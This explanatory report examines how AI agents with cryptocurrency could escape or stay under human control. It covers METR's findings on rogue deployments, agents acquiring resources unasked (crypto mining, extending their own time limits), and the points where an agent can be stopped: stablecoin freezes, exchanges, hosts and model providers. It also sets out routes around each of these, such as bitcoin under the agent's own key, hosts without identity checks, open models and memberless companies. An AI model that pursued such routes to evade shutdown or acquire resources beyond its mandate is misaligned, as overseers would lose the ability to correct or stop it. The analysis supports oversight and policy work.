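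*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (September 2026) describes server software that a person starts once. The software then rents more servers with bitcoin and passes its economic settings on to its copies. The researchers tested the actual code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, so the experiment can show that the mechanism works but not how real hosting companies would respond once they noticed the software.

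The most direct evidence on shutdown comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and its assessment is now more than half a year old.

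### Would it seek money nobody asked it to get?

AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as getting money or staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that crypto would be an attractive intermediate goal because it buys computing power, services and human labour. An agent might also use crypto as a shortcut. For example, an agent told to make a project successful might find that issuing a token is the quickest way to raise the numbers its developers measure.

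Some AI agents have sought resources without being asked. Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, discusses an earlier case. An automated research system from the Japanese company Sakana AI ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up its code. The system was seeking more computing time and didn't need money to try to get it.

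Simulations are harder to interpret. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents produced, traded and lent resources without any economic instructions, but they needed energy to keep operating, so the researchers had built in a reason to acquire it. A test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assigns agents to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shrinks it, so an agent that copies itself may simply be carrying out its assigned task. Results like these can show that agents will gather resources or replicate when a task calls for it, but not that they have a general drive to do so.

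An agent that wants resources may not need crypto to get them. The rogue deployments METR studied would run on computers the AI company already owns. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early METR paper, included making money "through freelance work or cybercrime" in its definition of autonomous replication, and either could pay in ordinary currency. The definition did not require an agent to steal its own model from a developer, because the model might already have leaked. The lack of identity checks in crypto matters more for an agent trying to survive outside a company than for one hiding inside it.

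### Old harms with a new actor?

Marino and Juels go further and argue that access to crypto creates kinds of AI harm that access to ordinary money does not. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey.

The first kind of harm, which they call *autonomy*, is that the scheme may keep collecting money from victims even after someone has switched the agent off. This is closer to the survey's execution autonomy than to an agent's ability to make its own choices. The second, *anonymity*, is that investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even tell that an agent rather than a person is behind it. The third, *automaticity*, is that a smart contract can hold a reward and release it once someone has met its conditions, so a person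 can act as the agent's accomplice without trusting it or knowing what it is. In the example, the agent uses the money it has collected to offer a bounty for killing politicians.

Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that human criminals already use blockchains in all these ways and that the agent is only a new actor. They answer that the new harms come from combining blockchains with the traits of AI agents, which can operate at great scale, make errors, develop goals nobody gave them and acquire dangerous abilities.

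Marino and Juels's answer is only partly convincing. A fraudulent contract is just as hard to remove whether a person or a program wrote it, and greater scale only enlarges an existing harm. Their point about intention is stronger, because police who catch a human fraudster have found someone who decided to commit the fraud, whereas an agent's operator may have wanted only to make a profit. They also concede that blockchains are less sovereign in practice than in principle, since stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and exchanges can identify customers. Several of the defences they propose rely on these powers.

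### Buterin and the Automaton

Vitalik Buterin has supported some combinations of AI and crypto for years. In a January 2024 essay, he was most comfortable with AIs participating in markets, as trading bots already did, and most wary of letting an AI set a system's rules. One of his reasons, as Crypto News Navigator restates it, is that crypto relies on open code for security, but publishing a model makes it much easier for attackers to work out how to fool it. Looking back on the essay on 9 February 2026, he said he worried that people think about crypto and AI from completely separate philosophical perspectives.

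Eight days later the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton. According to CryptoRank, he said he had built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". He argued that capable models still lacked "write access to the world" because a person had to open their accounts and approve their spending. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) summarises his vision as a web whose main users are agents that hold assets, trade and pay for their own computing in a closed loop, without human approval. Spore.fun's agents were already funding themselves and reproducing in 2024, so his claim to be first is doubtful.

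In a post on 19 February that began "Bro, this is wrong," Buterin objected to lengthening the feedback loop. He added that for now this produced "slop instead of solving useful problems for people", as quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, this "feedback distance", as he called it, was his central concern. The objection is compatible with his 2024 essay, because a trading bot can take part in a market while its owner still checks what it is doing, and Wen wanted to remove the owner. In March Buterin also described a danger for agents that do have owners. According to Basu (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Is Not Convinced AI Agents Are Ready*, he explained how malicious data in the Ethereum Name Service, which links readable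 names to crypto addresses, could trick an agent into paying the wrong person.

The disagreement is partly over whether the threat of running out of money can replace supervision. A market removes agents that fail to make money, but not those that make it by spamming or deceiving people. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* connects Automaton to a slower danger called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI systems take over economic roles. This could happen even if each individual agent could be stopped.

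## Who can still stop or restrict an AI agent with money

To escape human control, an agent needs money that nobody can freeze and sellers who don't ask who is paying. Suppose an agent holds its own key and 500 USDC, the dollar stablecoin that agents use most, and tries to rent a server for $15 a week. The blockchain will process the payment if the signature is valid, but several companies could still interfere. Circle, which issues USDC, could freeze the money. If the server company accepts only dollars, an exchange has to convert the USDC and could refuse. The server company and the company that provides the agent's language model could also refuse to serve it.

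### Four companies that could refuse

USDC is a smart contract, and Circle can use it to block an address. An agent whose address is blocked still has its key and can sign payments, but the contract no longer carries them out. Allen and colleagues write that Circle and its rival Tether freeze tokens at the request of sanctions authorities.

A freeze works only if Circle learns which address to block before the agent moves the money to a new one. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, which suggests that freezes miss much of this money. The agent could also hold DAI, a stablecoin with a more decentralised design. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, but their prices swing too much to be convenient for paying rent.

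An agent could split its money between stablecoins and bitcoin. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models open-ended decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. They weren't trying to hide anything, but an agent that followed this pattern would expose only its spending money, held in stablecoins, to a freeze.

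Many countries require crypto exchanges to identify their customers. An exchange that complies will ask who owns the agent's account before paying out dollars, and it may give that name to investigators. Marino and Juels list several ways around this, including exchanges that barely check their customers, exchanges in countries without such rules, and mixers, which pool many people's crypto to hide who paid whom. Governments have taken action against some of these services. US guidance has classed mixers as money transmitters since 2019, and Allen and colleagues describe this as the legal basis for the US prosecution over the mixer Tornado Cash. But the agent doesn't need an exchange if its server company accepts crypto.

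The server company can check who is renting, and such checks already hindered the models in the replication tests. It can also switch the machine off later. Crypto platforms also depend on server companies. Wu reports that in October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms within minutes, while the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks kept running.

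An agent might avoid the big cloud companies by using a network such as Akash or io.net, where many owners rent out their hardware for crypto tokens. These networks are small. Wu found that io.net lists 327,000 devices but only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day, and that Akash earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025. Their size would limit an agent trying to run thousands of copies of itself, but not one that needs a single machine. According to Allen and colleagues, small jobs such as running a model are also likely to be cheaper on these networks than at an ordinary cloud company.

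The model provider can stop the agent without touching its money or its server, because the agent cannot decide anything without a model. To avoid this, the agent could download an open model and run it on rented hardware, which would need to be more powerful than a $15 server. Wu describes an open model with 72 billion parameters that was trained in early 2026 by more than 70 independent operators rather than a single company. It matched commercially deployed open models on standard tests.

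An agent's money can be frozen if it is in USDC, which most agents use, but nobody can freeze bitcoin held under the agent's own key. Some suppliers sell computing without identity checks, and an agent with modest needs could probably manage with those. It would have fewer hosts to choose from, perhaps a weaker model, and volatile savings if it held bitcoin. All four companies can act against an agent only after they notice it.

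Developers can build in their own restrictions. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps written into smart contracts, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions if its spending suddenly speeds up. These would help with an agent that makes mistakes, like Lobstar Wilde, but a developer who wants an unstoppable agent would leave them out.

### Lending an agent permission instead of a key

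In 2025, Google and a group of payment companies introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent buy things without having its own money. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy, and others can check the purchase against it.

Suppose a customer wants running shoes for no more than $120. She signs a mandate with that limit, and the agent finds a pair for $105. The shop and the payment company check her signature and the terms, and the payment goes through on her card. They could reject a $140 pair for exceeding the limit. She can revoke the mandate before the agent buys anything, and if the shoes never arrive, she can dispute the charge with her card company. The agent never has money that it could spend on a server for itself.

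Visa and Mastercard are also developing products that let agents shop for consumers over the existing card networks. Their advantage is that shops already accept cards and cardholders can already dispute a charge. At the beginning of 2026, *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in mid-November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Wagman, a Harvard fellow who founded an AI company, expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should. Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for each purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

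AP2 also supports stablecoins, so a user can keep control of an agent even when it pays in crypto. The user can authorise the agent to spend a limited amount of USDC from a wallet the user controls, and can later withdraw that permission. An agent with its own key needs no permission, and others can cut off its access only by freezing the tokens or taking over the machine that holds the key. Paying in crypto still weakens the protection after a purchase, because the user has no card company to turn to.

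A mandate can fail to stop an agent from making bad purchases within its spending limit. Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit and every seller delivers what the agent ordered, so the signed mandate doesn't help the family. Wagman proposes mandates that also record priorities and conditions, such as asking before buying anything nonrefundable.

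Most of the models that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested did not stay within users' spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). This is another reason to have a server enforce the cap, as Coinbase now does.

### Who answers for an agent's payments

Under current US law, an AI agent is never liable. The law firm Gamma Law explains that software cannot own property, take on legal obligations or pay damages (reported in PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). An agent may control a wallet in practice, but a court must look for a user, developer, platform or other legal person to hold responsible.

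Several parties may contribute to the same mistake. In Wagman's holiday example, the user may have given vague instructions, the model may have misread them, and the airline's agent may have persuaded it to accept worse terms. No rule settles in advance who bears the loss. Wagman suggests that whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should bear it. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses that had not adopted chip cards bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

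Wu writes that existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but is hard to apply to agents that anonymous developers run on decentralised networks.

Financial regulation doesn't fill this gap. US rules mostly cover exchanges and similar businesses, not people who hold their own keys, according to Allen and colleagues. Guidance issued in 2013 by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, classes exchanges as money transmitters but not ordinary users who hold and spend crypto. An agent that pays other agents directly from its own wallet seems to count as a user. Running a mixer can count as operating a regulated business, so the rules might cover an agent that runs one for others, but it is then unclear who the operator is.

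### Could an agent have a company of its own?

Software cannot own property in the United States, but a company can. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that this is enough. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin lets software control wealth "in its own right", without a bank account in somebody's name. He proposed giving such software a limited liability company (LLC), a common and very flexible type of American business whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

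1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives the company an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which it must act as the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

If this works, the company can sign a lease, own a server or sue, and no person inside it can overrule the software. The software doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern suggests it could be as simple as an online broker for cloud computing.

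State laws generally dissolve a company that has lost its last member. A uniform act on which more than 20 states base their LLC laws allows 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that both limits are only defaults, so the founder can extend or remove them before leaving.

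The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer argues that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC, and that courts would not let software take one over. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute explicitly lets a company continue for a time without members. This answers the argument from the definition well, but it is less convincing about how long the company can last, because a court might decide that legislators meant only to allow time to find a new member.

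A founder might not need to win that argument. Bayern also describes two companies that own each other, so that each has a member but no person is left in charge. Another of his designs has 1,000 members, most of them strangers to each other, and requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them to always vote no, so that no change passes. A law that only banned companies without members would not cover either arrangement.

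In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warns that companies with no human controllers would probably do best in crime, because software has no body for the police to catch and no fear of punishment. The software could use a company's identity to trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was software. LoPucki adds that most US states sold anonymous companies, that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move to another jurisdiction if its own becomes stricter.

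These are real weaknesses in company law, and human criminals use them too. But a company would also expose an agent in ways a wallet doesn't, because it has a registered name, people can sue it, and the state can seek to dissolve it. Bayern acknowledges that the software would need to know how to hire a lawyer, or the company could lose a lawsuit by failing to respond. A company is more useful to an agent that wants to do business openly than to one that wants to avoid the authorities, which may be safer with only a private key.

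Some states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed laws against AI personhood (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*). These laws might not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person is the company and the software only directs it. Arbel (2026) instead proposes an "A-corp" that AIs run but humans own, so a court could trace the AIs' actions to a human owner. The A-corp would also own the computing power and other resources the AIs need, which would give them a reason to protect it from fines and lawsuits.

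### A separate market for agents

Another way to restrict agents is to limit the market in which they trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents deal with each other. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by their permeability, meaning how freely money and other effects cross into the human economy. A test market with play money is designed and almost impermeable. Agents buying data with USDC are already trading in the human economy, and Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, permeable market of this kind to emerge by accident unless people change course.

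One reason for wanting a barrier between AI agents' markets and the wider economy is the speed of automated trading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, such trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in the US stock market before people could react. If agents trade with each other that fast in a market connected to the wider economy, a crash in their market could spread to everyone else. A separate currency for agents might provide some protection.

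The paper gives an example of how such a currency could be useful even if it were worth nothing in dollars. Two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which it later spends on something its own user cares about more.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They consider letting agents exchange their currency for conventional money, for instance to get a computing budget, with rules and perhaps human oversight at the point of exchange.

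A market like this probably would not stay contained once its currency had a dollar price. An agent with enough of the currency could pay for servers and human help outside the market. People would buy the currency as an investment, and they would then lose real money in a crash among the agents. The operator could limit how much anyone may convert each day, but two users could get around the limit by transferring the currency inside the market and settling in USDC outside it. They might not even need the operator's currency, since outsiders can create their own, as an anonymous stranger did with GOAT without asking Andy Ayrey. Tomašev and colleagues themselves write that no single actor controls how permeable such an economy is. A barrier might hold while the currency is worth little, but the incentive to get around it would grow with the price.
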